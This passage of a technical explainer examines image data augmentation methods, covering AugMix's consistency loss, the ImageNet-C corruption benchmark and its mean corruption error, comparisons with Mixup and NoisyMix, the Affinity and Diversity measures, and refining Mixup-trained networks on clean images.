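Suppose the network gives "dog" 90% on the original and 60% and 30% on the two AugMix versions, with the rest going to "wolf". The average prediction is 60% dog and 40% wolf. The three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the divergence is their average, about 0.137. It falls to zero only if all three predictions are the same. They could be identical and wrong, so the loss also needs the cross-entropy term.

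Hendrycks and colleagues note that the divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 6.9 for ImageNet. For three predictions there is a much tighter bound. Since M contains a third of each prediction, M(c) is at least p₀(c)/3, and the ratio p₀(c)/M(c) is at most 3. Then

KL(p₀‖M) ≤ Σ p₀(c) ln 3 = ln 3

and the same holds for p₁ and p₂. Their average is therefore at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10, however many classes there are. It reaches this value if the network is certain of a different class for each version, such as dog, wolf and cat. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the divergence as the average information that a class drawn from one of the predictions gives about which prediction it came from. There are only three possible answers, and identifying one of three equally likely answers takes exactly ln 3 nats.

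Comparing the original with only one AugMix version works less well, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and adding a third version helps only marginally.

### Separate rows for the images and the loss

The label appears only in the cross-entropy term, which uses only the clean photograph. A network trained with the full method therefore learns the classes from clean photographs and learns from the AugMix images to keep its predictions stable. Clean test photographs in the train-test grid are thus a familiar kind of image for such a network.

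Without the consistency loss, the AugMix images can only affect training if they carry labels themselves. Removing the loss therefore also changes which images have labels:

| Training | Images with labels | Consistency loss | Images per photograph at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean photographs | No | 1 |
| AugMix images alone | AugMix images | No | 1 |
| Full AugMix training | Clean photographs | Yes, with two AugMix versions | 3 |

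The version without the loss needs its own row in the grid but not its own column, because an AugMix test set contains only images. This row is the cleaner test of whether training and testing on the same kind of image helps. Full AugMix training shows what the published method achieves, but a high score on AugMix images could come from training on them, from the loss or from both. The extra row takes little programming, because the published code has a switch that turns the loss off.

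### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their classifiers mainly on corrupted photographs, not on AugMix images. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced, applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
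- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of each of the 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions. They supply four others, including speckle noise and mud-like spatter, that researchers can use to choose settings.

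Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every result with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c, let E(s, c) be a classifier's top-1 error at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums over the five severities

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a worse network can score above 100%.

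mCE is a classifier's error divided by AlexNet's on the same corruption, averaged over all corruptions, so an mCE of 70% does not mean that the classifier gets 70% of the images wrong. For example, using invented numbers, suppose AlexNet's error is 90% on noise and 50% on brightness, while the new network's is 72% and 30%. The corruption errors are then 80% and 60%, which gives an mCE of 70%, although the network's average error is only 51%. Reducing the network's error by 9 points would lower the corruption error by 10 points for noise but by 18 for brightness, so the same improvement lowers mCE more on corruptions where AlexNet's error was lower.

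A lower mCE can also come from better accuracy on photographs in general. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract a network's error on clean photographs from its error on corrupted ones, then divide by the same difference for AlexNet. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more.

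### ResNet-50 results on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AugMix and several other methods. All figures are percentages, and lower is better:

| Training method | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| Random AutoAugment | 23.6 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and stylised photographs | 25.2 | 64.9 |

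Both AutoAugment versions leave out the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. Random AutoAugment uses the same operations as AugMix, but without the blending or the consistency loss. Adding stylised photographs to AugMix lowers the mCE further but raises the clean error by 2.8 points.

AugMix improved on standard training for all 15 corruptions. The average corruption error fell by about 14 points for noise and blur and 13 for digital corruptions, but only 9 for weather. The largest improvement was on contrast, where the corruption error fell from 79% to 58%. Although Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast operation, they kept autocontrast and equalising, which also change contrast. The training and test distortions therefore still overlap, which may explain part of the improvement.

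The standard network's training length is unstated, which makes both its clean error and its mCE harder to compare with AugMix's. If that network trained for fewer than AugMix's 180 epochs, part of the 12.2-point fall in mCE may come from longer training.

Longer training alone probably explains little of the improvement in clean error, since it did not lower the error of the standard ResNet-50 in the Mixup experiments of Zhang and colleagues. They did not measure mCE, so their results can't be used to check this for corrupted photographs. The AutoAugment row is a better comparison, because both models were trained for 180 epochs. AugMix's mCE is 4.3 points lower and its clean error 0.4 points lower. It did better on 12 of the 15 corruptions, but clearly worse on pixelation (69% against 57%).

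AugMix also slows training. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) found in *PRIME* that it took 1.20 times as long as standard training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Making the images can be slow even without the loss. The developers of Composer, a training library, report that generating AugMix images as Hendrycks and colleagues do can make training take 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the network.

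Published mCE figures also differ for what look like the same classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7% for a standard ResNet-50, while the AugMix paper's table gives 80.6%, though both list a clean error of 23.9%. For the AugMix network, the paper gives an mCE of 68.4%, but the notes to the released code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, give 65.3%. The clean accuracy in the notes, 77.53%, is practically the same as in the paper. Modas and colleagues use the lower mCE figure for each network.

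A likely reason is that the teams prepared the corrupted images or calculated AlexNet's errors differently. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C. The two standard ResNet-50 results differ by only 1 or 2 points on noise but by 9 on fog and 8 on brightness and contrast. A small general difference in network quality would not easily produce such uneven gaps.

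The mCEs of the two networks being compared have to come from the same set of measurements. AugMix lowers the mCE by similar amounts in both sets, 12.2 points (80.6 to 68.4) in one and 11.4 points (76.7 to 65.3) in the other. Taking one mCE from each set would give a reduction of either 8.3 or 15.3 points.

Modas and colleagues report plain accuracy, which doesn't require the AlexNet calculation. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 38.1% for the standard network and 48.3% for AugMix, while clean accuracy was 76.1% and 77.5%. Accuracy therefore falls by 38.0 points from clean to corrupted photographs with standard training, and by 29.2 points with AugMix. Most of AugMix's 10.2-point gain on corrupted photographs comes from better resistance to corruption, since clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. The AugMix network still misclassifies just over half of the corrupted photographs.

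### How much each part contributes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on the CIFAR datasets, using a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with wider layers). CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 types of corruption to the CIFAR test photographs. Their scores are plain average errors, with no division by AlexNet's:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
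| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random distortions, no blending | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random distortions and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| AugMix images alone | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Full AugMix training | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the AugMix images account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points of improvement, or 88%. Most of that comes from the random distortions. Blending them lowers the error by another 3.9 points, and adding the consistency loss lowers it by a further 1.9. The loss matters more on CIFAR-100-C, where it contributes 3.9 of the 17.4 points of improvement. Blending and the loss each lower the error whether or not the other is used.

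Adding the loss also moves the labels to the clean photographs and triples the number of images per step, so the 1.9 points don't measure the effect of the loss alone. Training on three labelled AugMix images at each step, without the loss, would show how much the extra images contribute.

It is unclear whether the same proportions hold on ImageNet. According to Composer's documentation, AugMix images alone raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 0.5 points, compared with the 1.5 points that Hendrycks and colleagues report with the loss. This suggests that the loss contributes more to accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs than the CIFAR results indicate. However, the Composer version includes the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, so the loss is not the only difference, and the 0.5 points is a rounded figure.

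The choice of distortions can matter more than the consistency loss. PRIME (Modas et al.) blends chains of distortions much as AugMix does, but uses random filters, smooth warps and colour changes. A ResNet-50 trained on PRIME images without the consistency loss reached 55.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.3% for AugMix with the loss. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 77.5%. Random filters can blur or sharpen a picture, so some of PRIME's advantage may come from distortions that more closely resemble the test corruptions.

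### AugMix and Mixup on corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared AugMix with Mixup on four types of network. These are the average errors on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent:

| Network | Standard | Mixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 30.8 | 24.6 | 15.0 |
| DenseNet | 30.7 | 24.6 | 12.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 26.9 | 22.3 | 11.2 |
| ResNeXt | 27.5 | 22.6 | 10.9 |
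| Mean | 29.0 | 23.5 | 12.5 |

Mixup removes 5.5 points of error on average and AugMix removes 16.5, and the methods rank the same way for every network. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the mean errors are almost equal, at 5.4% for standard training, 5.2% for Mixup and 5.1% for AugMix. Someone choosing a method by clean accuracy alone would therefore miss nearly all of the difference between them.

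Other teams have confirmed the CIFAR-10-C result. *NoisyMix* reports accuracies of 73.8% for standard training, 80.4% for Mixup and 88.8% for AugMix, using a ResNet-18 and five runs per method. The worst AugMix run (88.1%) was well above the best Mixup run (80.9%). Modas and colleagues measured 74.0% for standard training and 88.6% for AugMix, also with a ResNet-18.

AugMix's effect on clean accuracy is less reliable. On CIFAR-100, *NoisyMix* reports that accuracy fell from 77.7% to 77.0% for ResNet-18 but rose from 79.0% to 80.5% for a Wide ResNet. Modas and colleagues found that it rose by 1.5 points with ResNet-18.

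AugMix's advantage over Mixup is much smaller on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. *NoisyMix* tested publicly available ResNet-50 networks and found average accuracies of 39.2% for standard training, 46.2% for Mixup and 48.3% for AugMix. Mixup's gain over standard training was about three quarters of AugMix's, compared with a third in the four-network CIFAR-10-C comparison. The 2.1-point difference between Mixup and AugMix is only a rough guide, because the released networks may have trained for different lengths of time. Still, AugMix's large advantage on CIFAR-10-C can't be assumed to hold on ImageNet.

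The two methods differ far more in how stable their predictions are. ImageNet-P, also from Hendrycks and Dietterich, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The mean flip rate measures how often the predicted class changes, again relative to AlexNet. *NoisyMix* gives 58.0% for standard training, 56.4% for Mixup and 37.6% for AugMix. One would expect AugMix to have a lower rate, because its loss penalises different predictions for versions of the same photograph. Some sequences rotate or shift the picture, as AugMix does in training, but Hendrycks and colleagues found a larger improvement on motion blur than on these, with the flip rate falling from 62% to 30%.

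### Combining AugMix with Mixup

Although both methods help on their own, Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C to 13.3%, from 11.2% with AugMix alone. That is still far below the 22.3% error with Mixup alone, but slightly above the error with AugMix images and no consistency loss. The researchers suggest that the additional mixing produces more images that resemble a class other than the labelled one, a problem known as manifold intrusion.

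*NoisyMix* successfully combined related ideas. It makes AugMix versions of two photographs, then blends the two originals, say at 70% dog and 30% car, and blends their AugMix versions with the same weights. The label loss compares the prediction for the clean blend with the soft label, and the consistency loss penalizes differences between the predictions for the clean and AugMix blends. The two losses do not conflict because both blends contain the same objects in the same proportions.

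The method also blends pairs inside the network, at its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between the pixels and the class probabilities), and adds random noise. The effect of each part shows up in tests of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, with accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.0 | 47.4 |
| AugMix images alone | 79.1 | 64.0 |
| AugMix images and consistency loss | 80.5 | 66.9 |
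| The same, with blended pairs | 82.1 | 69.3 |
| The same, with blended pairs and noise | 81.3 | 71.9 |

Blending pairs raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by 2.4 points even without noise, so noise cannot be the only reason the combination worked. Adding noise to AugMix without blending pairs left accuracy almost unchanged at 66.7%, but adding it with blended pairs raised accuracy by a further 2.6 points.

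The matched blends are one plausible reason for the different outcomes. Hendrycks and colleagues say little about how they combined the methods, but "on top of Mixup" suggests that they blended the pair first and then distorted the result. A network would then have to recognise a faint car in several differently distorted versions of a blended picture. The order also matters for operations such as equalising, because equalising a blended picture gives a different result from blending two equalised photographs. NoisyMix applies AugMix to each photograph before blending.

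The experiments also differ in other ways, and neither paper separates the effects. If the failed combination followed the usual schedule for its network, it trained for 100 epochs before being tested on CIFAR-10-C, while the NoisyMix networks trained for 200. Mixup benefits from longer training, at least on ImageNet. Blending at the hidden layers may also avoid some of the confusing pictures that blending pixels creates. A direct test would keep the network and schedule fixed, blend only pixels, and change only whether the blending comes before or after the distortion.

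On ImageNet-C, the NoisyMix network reached 52.3%, 4.0 points above AugMix. Part of that advantage comes from training with white noise, which is similar to some of the test corruptions. Without the three noise corruptions, NoisyMix scores 52.4% and AugMix 50.5%, a difference of 1.9 points.

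## Classifiers trained on clean images and tested on altered ones

The top row of the train-test grid shows how classifiers trained only on clean photographs perform on altered ones. *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation* (Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin et al., 2021; preprint 2020) measured this for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Most were single operations, such as rotation, blur or a patch of noise, applied at various strengths.

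WRN-28-2, a small Wide ResNet with 28 layers, classified 89.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of the clean ImageNet images correctly. The CIFAR-10 figure is low because "clean" is defined more strictly there, excluding even random cropping and flipping. Flipping half of the training images from left to right raises accuracy to about 93%, and adding random crops raises it to 95%. An augmentation that gains 2 points over the 89.7% baseline therefore helps less than flipping alone.

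### Affinity and Diversity

In the preprint, Affinity is A(clean, altered) − A(clean, clean), which is the same-model gap with its sign reversed. Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. A more varied set of images should be harder to fit, so the loss stays higher.

Unlike Affinity, Diversity requires a new network for each augmentation, so measuring it takes as much compute as training with the augmentation and checking the accuracy directly. A version that takes less compute uses the loss from early in training. On CIFAR-10, the average loss over the first 10 of 222 epochs had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the full measure.

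The published version changes both measures to ratios. Affinity becomes the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on clean ones, and Diversity becomes the training loss on altered images divided by the training loss on clean ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues don't explain the change, but a likely reason is that ratios are easier to compare between datasets with different baselines. For example, a 15-point fall in accuracy gives an Affinity of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on ImageNet.

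For a single network and test set, both versions of Affinity rank augmentations in the same order, because the ratio equals 1 plus the difference divided by the clean accuracy, which is fixed. But they can rank networks differently. If one network falls from 90% to 75% and another from 60% to 47%, the first loses more points (15 against 13) but keeps a larger fraction of its accuracy (0.83 against 0.78).

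Robustness studies make the same measurement as Affinity, but they use it to compare classifiers on the same altered images, rather than to compare alterations using one classifier. The standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on clean photographs to 38.1% on ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C has an Affinity of −38.0 percentage points, or 0.50 as a ratio, for that classifier.

### An example with two classes

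Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues illustrate Affinity with two overlapping clouds of points. For a numerical version, suppose each image is a point on a plane. The points of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −1 on the horizontal axis for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier puts its boundary at 0 and assigns everything to the right of it to the +1 class. It is correct with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

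If both clouds move right by 1, their centres are at 0 and 2. The classifier then gets half of one class right and Φ(2) = 97.7% of the other, for an average of 73.9%, so the Affinity is −10.3 points. If both clouds move up by 1 instead, accuracy stays at 84.1% and the Affinity is zero, because the classifier ignores vertical position. The KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions, which does not depend on any classifier, is 1²/2 = 0.5 in both cases.

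Affinity also depends on which classifier is used to measure it. The upward move doesn't lower the better classifier's accuracy, but a worse classifier, with its boundary tilted by 45 degrees, would drop from 76.0% on the original points to 71.1% on the moved ones.

A low Affinity can have several causes. Each change below lowers the original classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9%:

| Change | Original classifier | Best classifier after retraining |
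|---|---|---|
| Both clouds move right by 1 | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| The centres move closer together, to −0.64 and 0.64 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 15% of each class moves into the other class's cloud but keeps its old label | 73.9% | 73.9% |

When both clouds move right, the classes are as easy to separate as before and only the boundary is in the wrong place. The classifier is fragile, and retraining would recover all 10.3 points. When the centres move closer together, the data points contain less information about their class, as photographs do after heavy blurring, and retraining can't restore that information.

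If altering an image changes its class but the image keeps its original label, that label is wrong. For example, recolouring a bird can make it look like another species. The original classifier would still be right 84.1% of the time if it were measured against corrected labels.

Affinity is −10.3 points whether the classifier is fragile, the alteration removed information, or the labels are wrong. Training a second classifier on the altered images would identify the first case, because accuracy would recover only if the original classifier was fragile. Someone would have to relabel a sample of the altered images by eye to distinguish lost information from wrong labels.

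### Why neither measure is enough

On CIFAR-10, images that a classifier handles badly are often still useful for training. Several augmentations with an Affinity below −15 points (0.83 as a ratio) raised test accuracy by more than 2 points. They included rotating half of the images by 45 degrees, blanking out a 16-pixel square, and some combinations of flipping, cropping and blanking.

Accuracy on rotated images fell by more than the Affinity indicates, because half of the images in that test were upright. Average accuracy fell by more than 15 points, so accuracy on the rotated half must have fallen by more than 30, to below about 60%. Yet training with these rotations raised accuracy on ordinary, upright test images to about 92%.

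Affinity falls in a straight line as the share of altered images grows, but the accuracy of a network trained on them does not. These are accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered either half of the training images or all of them:

| Alteration | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped left to right | 93 | 89 |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 92 | 41 |
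| Flipped upside down | 90 | 40 |
| Blurred | 89 | 54 |
| Colours inverted | 88 | 58 |

Altering all the images instead of half doubles the loss in Affinity. For upside-down images, it also lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 40%, because the network no longer trains on any upright photographs. Training on altered images therefore reduces clean accuracy much less if the network also trains on clean ones. AugMix and Mixup usually include some clean images. Full AugMix training uses the clean photograph at every step, and about two in five Mixup blends are practically clean at α = 0.2.

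Flipping images left to right at random raises accuracy by about 3 points because this gives the network two versions of each photograph. Flipping every image gives it no more distinct images than before, and its accuracy is slightly below the baseline, even though mirror images look natural.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered every training image once and reused the result in every epoch, so the number of distinct images stayed the same. Almost all augmentations then led to worse results than training on clean images. The only gains came from cropping and were smaller than the standard error. They conclude that augmentation helps only when it increases the number of distinct training images.

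High Diversity does not guarantee that an augmentation is useful either. If an augmentation made every CIFAR-10 image completely black, a network could do no better than give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. This loss is very high, but the network would learn nothing about the classes. Measuring Affinity would reveal the problem, because a classifier trained on clean images would get only 10% of the black images right.

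Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that Affinity and Diversity together describe the results much better. Among augmentations with similar values on one measure, those with higher values on the other generally gave better accuracy. When they compared augmentations in pairs, the one with the higher test accuracy also had higher Affinity, Diversity or both in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet.

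These percentages are less impressive than they look. If one augmentation has higher Affinity and the other has higher Diversity, the pair passes regardless of which gives better accuracy. Such pairs are probably common, because a stronger distortion tends to lower Affinity and raise Diversity. Even if the two measures were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, 75% of pairs would pass. A harder test would use only pairs in which one augmentation scores higher on both measures, but the paper doesn't report those separately.

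The ImageNet evidence is also weaker. Each result comes from a single run, while the CIFAR-10 results are averages over ten. The best ImageNet augmentations in the plots improve on the baseline by only about 0.6 points, compared with about 6 on CIFAR-10. Differences that small could be due to chance, so the ImageNet results are better evidence of which augmentations do harm than of which help most.

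### Mixup and AugMix in these measurements

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested three published methods on CIFAR-10: Mixup, AutoAugment and RandAugment. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations without first searching for good combinations. Mixup had the highest Affinity of the three and RandAugment the lowest. The paper plots these values but does not print them, though the data behind the plots can be downloaded.

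The paper and its appendix don't explain how the researchers scored Mixup images. Their definition of Affinity keeps the original label of each altered image, which makes sense for a rotated photograph but not for a blend of two. The scoring rule can change the result greatly. For example, a perfect classifier might always name the class of the more heavily weighted photograph in CIFAR-10 blends with α = 1. If that class counts as correct, the classifier scores 100% and the Affinity is zero. If the class of the first photograph in the pair always counts as correct, the classifier scores about 55% and the Affinity is about −45 points. This is because the first photograph is the fainter one half of the time, and in those cases the classifier is right only when both photographs show the same class.

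Mixup's Diversity is also hard to compare with that of other methods. If the training loss uses soft labels, as it normally does with Mixup, even a perfect network's loss cannot fall below 0.45 nats on CIFAR-10 at α = 1. Part of Mixup's Diversity would then come from the labels rather than the variety of the images.

The tests did not include AugMix. On ImageNet, they covered seven of its nine operations separately (all except vertical shifts and vertical shearing), along with 58 random combinations of operations. AugMix also blends the distorted copies with the original photograph, which none of these tests did. Since the original has half the weight on average in an AugMix image, a classifier trained on clean images would probably do better on AugMix images than on the same distortions without blending. However, blending also adds double outlines, which could cause new errors.

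The ImageNet experiments did not include Mixup either, so they leave both A(clean, AugMix) and A(clean, Mixup) empty. These cells are among the easiest in the grid to fill, because anyone with a publicly available ResNet-50 could create the two sets of 50,000 altered validation images and test the model on them without training anything.

### Measuring diversity from predictions

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *DivAug*, propose a measure of diversity that does not require a new network for each augmentation. They make several altered versions of a photograph, run them through an existing classifier and measure how much its predictions vary. If pₖ is the list of class probabilities for version k and p̄ is the average of these lists, the Variance Diversity is

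V = average over k of Σ (pₖ(c) − p̄(c))², summed over the classes c

The three predictions in the consistency-loss example gave "dog" 90%, 60% and 30%, with the rest going to "wolf". Their squared distances from the average prediction are 0.18, 0 and 0.18, so V, the mean of these distances, is 0.12. AugMix's consistency loss measures the same kind of disagreement with a different formula. Both can be calculated without the correct label.

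The connection with training loss comes from approximating the loss around the average prediction. For cross-entropy with the correct class y, this gives

average loss ≈ −ln p̄(y) + Var(p(y)) / (2p̄(y)²)

If the photograph shows a dog, the first term is −ln 0.6 = 0.511. The variance of the three dog probabilities is 0.06, so the second term is 0.06/(2 × 0.36) = 0.083. Their sum is 0.594, close to the exact average loss of 0.607. Predictions that vary more produce a higher loss, so training to lower the loss tends to make the network's predictions for different versions more similar. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between Variance Diversity and the original loss-based Diversity.

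The researchers used the new measure to design an augmentation method, also called DivAug. It creates a set of randomly altered versions of each photograph, then selects some for which the model's predictions are far apart. They compared it with AutoAugment, RandAugment and Fast AutoAugment, a quicker search method designed to keep the altered images close to the original distribution. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 reached 96.9% accuracy with DivAug, 96.4% with Fast AutoAugment, 96.3% with AutoAugment and 96.1% with RandAugment.

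RandAugment had higher diversity, lower Affinity and slightly lower accuracy than the two search methods. DivAug had the highest diversity and the lowest Affinity of all, but the best accuracy. Both outcomes would pass the pairwise test of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, so that test can predict little when the two measures disagree. Liu and colleagues suggest that there may be an ideal balance between Affinity and diversity, but they leave how to find it to future work.

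DivAug's higher accuracy may come partly from training on more altered images, not only from their diversity. In the CIFAR experiments, it trains on four altered versions of each photograph at every step, which Liu and colleagues estimate takes 4.5 times as much computation as RandAugment. They also trained a larger Wide ResNet on four versions picked at random. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 97.3% with RandAugment, 97.7% with the random picks and 98.1% with DivAug, so the extra versions could account for half of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, RandAugment and the random picks both reached 83.3%, so the extra versions alone brought no improvement. DivAug, which selects versions for the differences in the model's predictions on them, reached 84.2%.

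## Mixup-trained classifiers on blended and clean images

Affinity describes how a clean-trained classifier handles altered images. For the opposite case, He, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, trained networks with Mixup and other augmentations, then compared each network's loss on altered and unaltered images. They used CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer variant of ResNet, with α = 1 for Mixup. These are the cross-entropy losses:

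| Training | Loss on its own kind of training image | Loss on unaltered training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (cropping and flipping) | 0.0033 | 0.0011 |
| Mixup | 1.356 | 0.098 |
| Manifold Mixup | 1.253 | 0.067 |
| CutMix | 0.785 | 0.014 |
| AutoAugment | 0.245 | 0.0009 |

Manifold Mixup blends pairs at the hidden layers. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label according to area.

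These are all losses on training images, not test accuracies, so they can't go into the train-test grid. The table also lacks the standard network's loss on Mixup images, which we would need to compare the networks on the same test.

The Mixup network's loss is 1.356 on blends, nearly 14 times its loss on unaltered photographs. About 0.5 of the 1.356 is the entropy of the soft labels, which no classifier can remove. The other 0.86 comes from the difference between the network's predictions and the labels. A network that recognised both objects in every blend but couldn't judge their weights could give each class 50%, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The Mixup network's loss is almost twice that, so it probably fails to recognise both objects in many of the blends, even though it trained on these photographs for 400 epochs.

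The Mixup network's loss on unaltered photographs is 0.098, about 90 times that of the standard network, but a network with this loss could still classify every photograph correctly. Since e^(−0.098) ≈ 0.91, the Mixup network gives the right class a geometric mean probability of about 91%, compared with 99.9% for the standard network.

An average loss of 0.098 doesn't by itself prove that the Mixup-trained network classifies nearly all the photographs correctly. When the network misclassifies a photograph, it gives the right class a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least 0.69. Up to 14% of the photographs could therefore be misclassified. However, Zhang and colleagues found very low error on real training photographs after Mixup training on CIFAR-10, so lower confidence probably explains much of the difference in loss. The AutoAugment row also fits this explanation, because AutoAugment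 distorts photographs heavily but keeps ordinary labels, and its network is as confident on unaltered photographs as the standard one.

In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) give a rough figure for how far clean-trained networks depart from linear behaviour on blended images. They fine-tuned four large networks on CIFAR-100 without Mixup, then blended pairs of training photographs with every weight equally likely. For each blend, they measured the KL divergence from the weighted average of the network's predictions for the two photographs to its prediction for the blend. A perfectly linear network would score zero. The averages ranged from 1.72 to 2.61 nats, and the divergence was largest for half-and-half blends.

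If these networks are nearly certain about their own training photographs, the weighted average is close to the Mixup label, and the divergence can be compared with the Mixup-trained network's 0.86 nats. Mixup training would then remove at least half of the avoidable loss on blends. The comparison is rough because the four networks have different designs and had already trained on ImageNet.

### Finishing the training without Mixup

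He et al. propose turning Mixup off for the last part of training, a step they call refinement. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR for 400 epochs with Mixup, then for 50 with only cropping and flipping, at the low learning rate (the size of each weight update) that the first stage had reached. The loss on unaltered training photographs fell from 0.098 to 0.0024, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8% on the right class.

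Their argument starts from a bound in statistical learning theory. Slightly simplified, it is

loss on new photographs ≤ loss on clean training photographs + O((V/(MN))^a) + ε

Here V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, N is the number of photographs, M is the number of altered versions of each, and a is between ½ and 1. The last term, ε, compares two gaps between altered and clean images, one on the training data and one on new data. He et al. assume that these gaps nearly cancel. Augmentation shrinks the middle term by increasing M, and refinement then reduces the first term.

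The bound is better as motivation than as proof because it treats altered versions of one photograph as independent photographs, and its middle term is far too large to guarantee anything for a network with millions of weights. Low training loss on clean images does not ensure high test accuracy either, since the standard network has a loss of only 0.0011 but the lowest test accuracy of the five networks.

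He and colleagues also explain this more intuitively by dividing an image's features into major ones, which largely determine the class, and minor ones, which are only weakly informative. In a picture of a digit, the contrast with the background is a major feature and the particular colour is a minor one. Heavy augmentation changes the minor features so much that the network learns to ignore them. This steers it towards a good solution but discards some useful information, which the network can recover by finishing its training on clean photographs.

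The test accuracies, in per cent, support refinement:

| Dataset and network | Standard | Mixup | Mixup with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 94.63 | 95.92 | 96.26 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 75.79 | 78.95 | 80.85 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 81.15 | 82.11 | 84.25 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, α = 0.2 | 76.39 | 77.47 | 77.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, α = 0.5 | 76.39 | 77.26 | 77.65 |
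| ImageNet, ResNet-101, α = 0.5 | 78.13 | 79.41 | 79.61 |

On CIFAR-100, refinement raises both networks' accuracy by about 2 points. It must do more than restore confidence, because raising a network's top probability for each image would not change which class it chooses.

The gain on ImageNet with α = 0.2 is only 0.22 points, or 110 of the 50,000 validation photographs, and the results have no error bars. The gain may be small partly because the network has already trained on many nearly clean blends at this α. If so, we would expect a larger gain at α = 0.5, and ResNet-50 did gain more there. On Tiny ImageNet, refinement also added more at α = 0.5 (1.7 points) than at α = 0.2 (1.1 points).

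Refinement made a much larger difference in object detection. He and colleagues used their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks as the starting point for detectors on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard detection dataset. They reported mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well detectors find objects, place boxes around them and name them. The mAP was 72.0 with standard pretraining, 67.4 with Mixup and 73.3 with refined Mixup. Refinement also raised the AutoAugment score from 70.5 to 73.1.

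ImageNet accuracy improved by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, while detection improved by 5.9 points. He and colleagues suggest that the augmentations train a network to ignore an object's position, which matters little for classification but is essential for detection. They didn't test this explanation separately, but the result shows that two networks with similar accuracy on clean images can differ greatly in detection.

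### Whether the extra epochs explain the gains

Refined networks train for 50 more epochs on CIFAR and 20 more on ImageNet. To check whether the extra training explains the gains, He and colleagues kept the total at 400 epochs and removed Mixup at different points, using PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with five runs per setting. They say the result confirms that refinement works without extra epochs. However, they only plot the test errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1.9-point gain remains.

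Their experiments with AutoAugment also suggest that the kind of image used in the final epochs matters more than the number of epochs. Increasing PreActResNet-18's training from 400 to 1,000 epochs lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.33% to 78.16%. Refinement for another 200 epochs then raised it to 80.38%.

The ImageNet results have no such control. The learning rate can't explain the gain, because the refined Mixup networks kept the final rate from their first stage. But 20 more epochs of Mixup, or chance, might have produced some of the 0.22-point gain. The detection result is harder to dismiss because the difference is so large, though a network with 20 more epochs of Mixup would have been a useful comparison there too.

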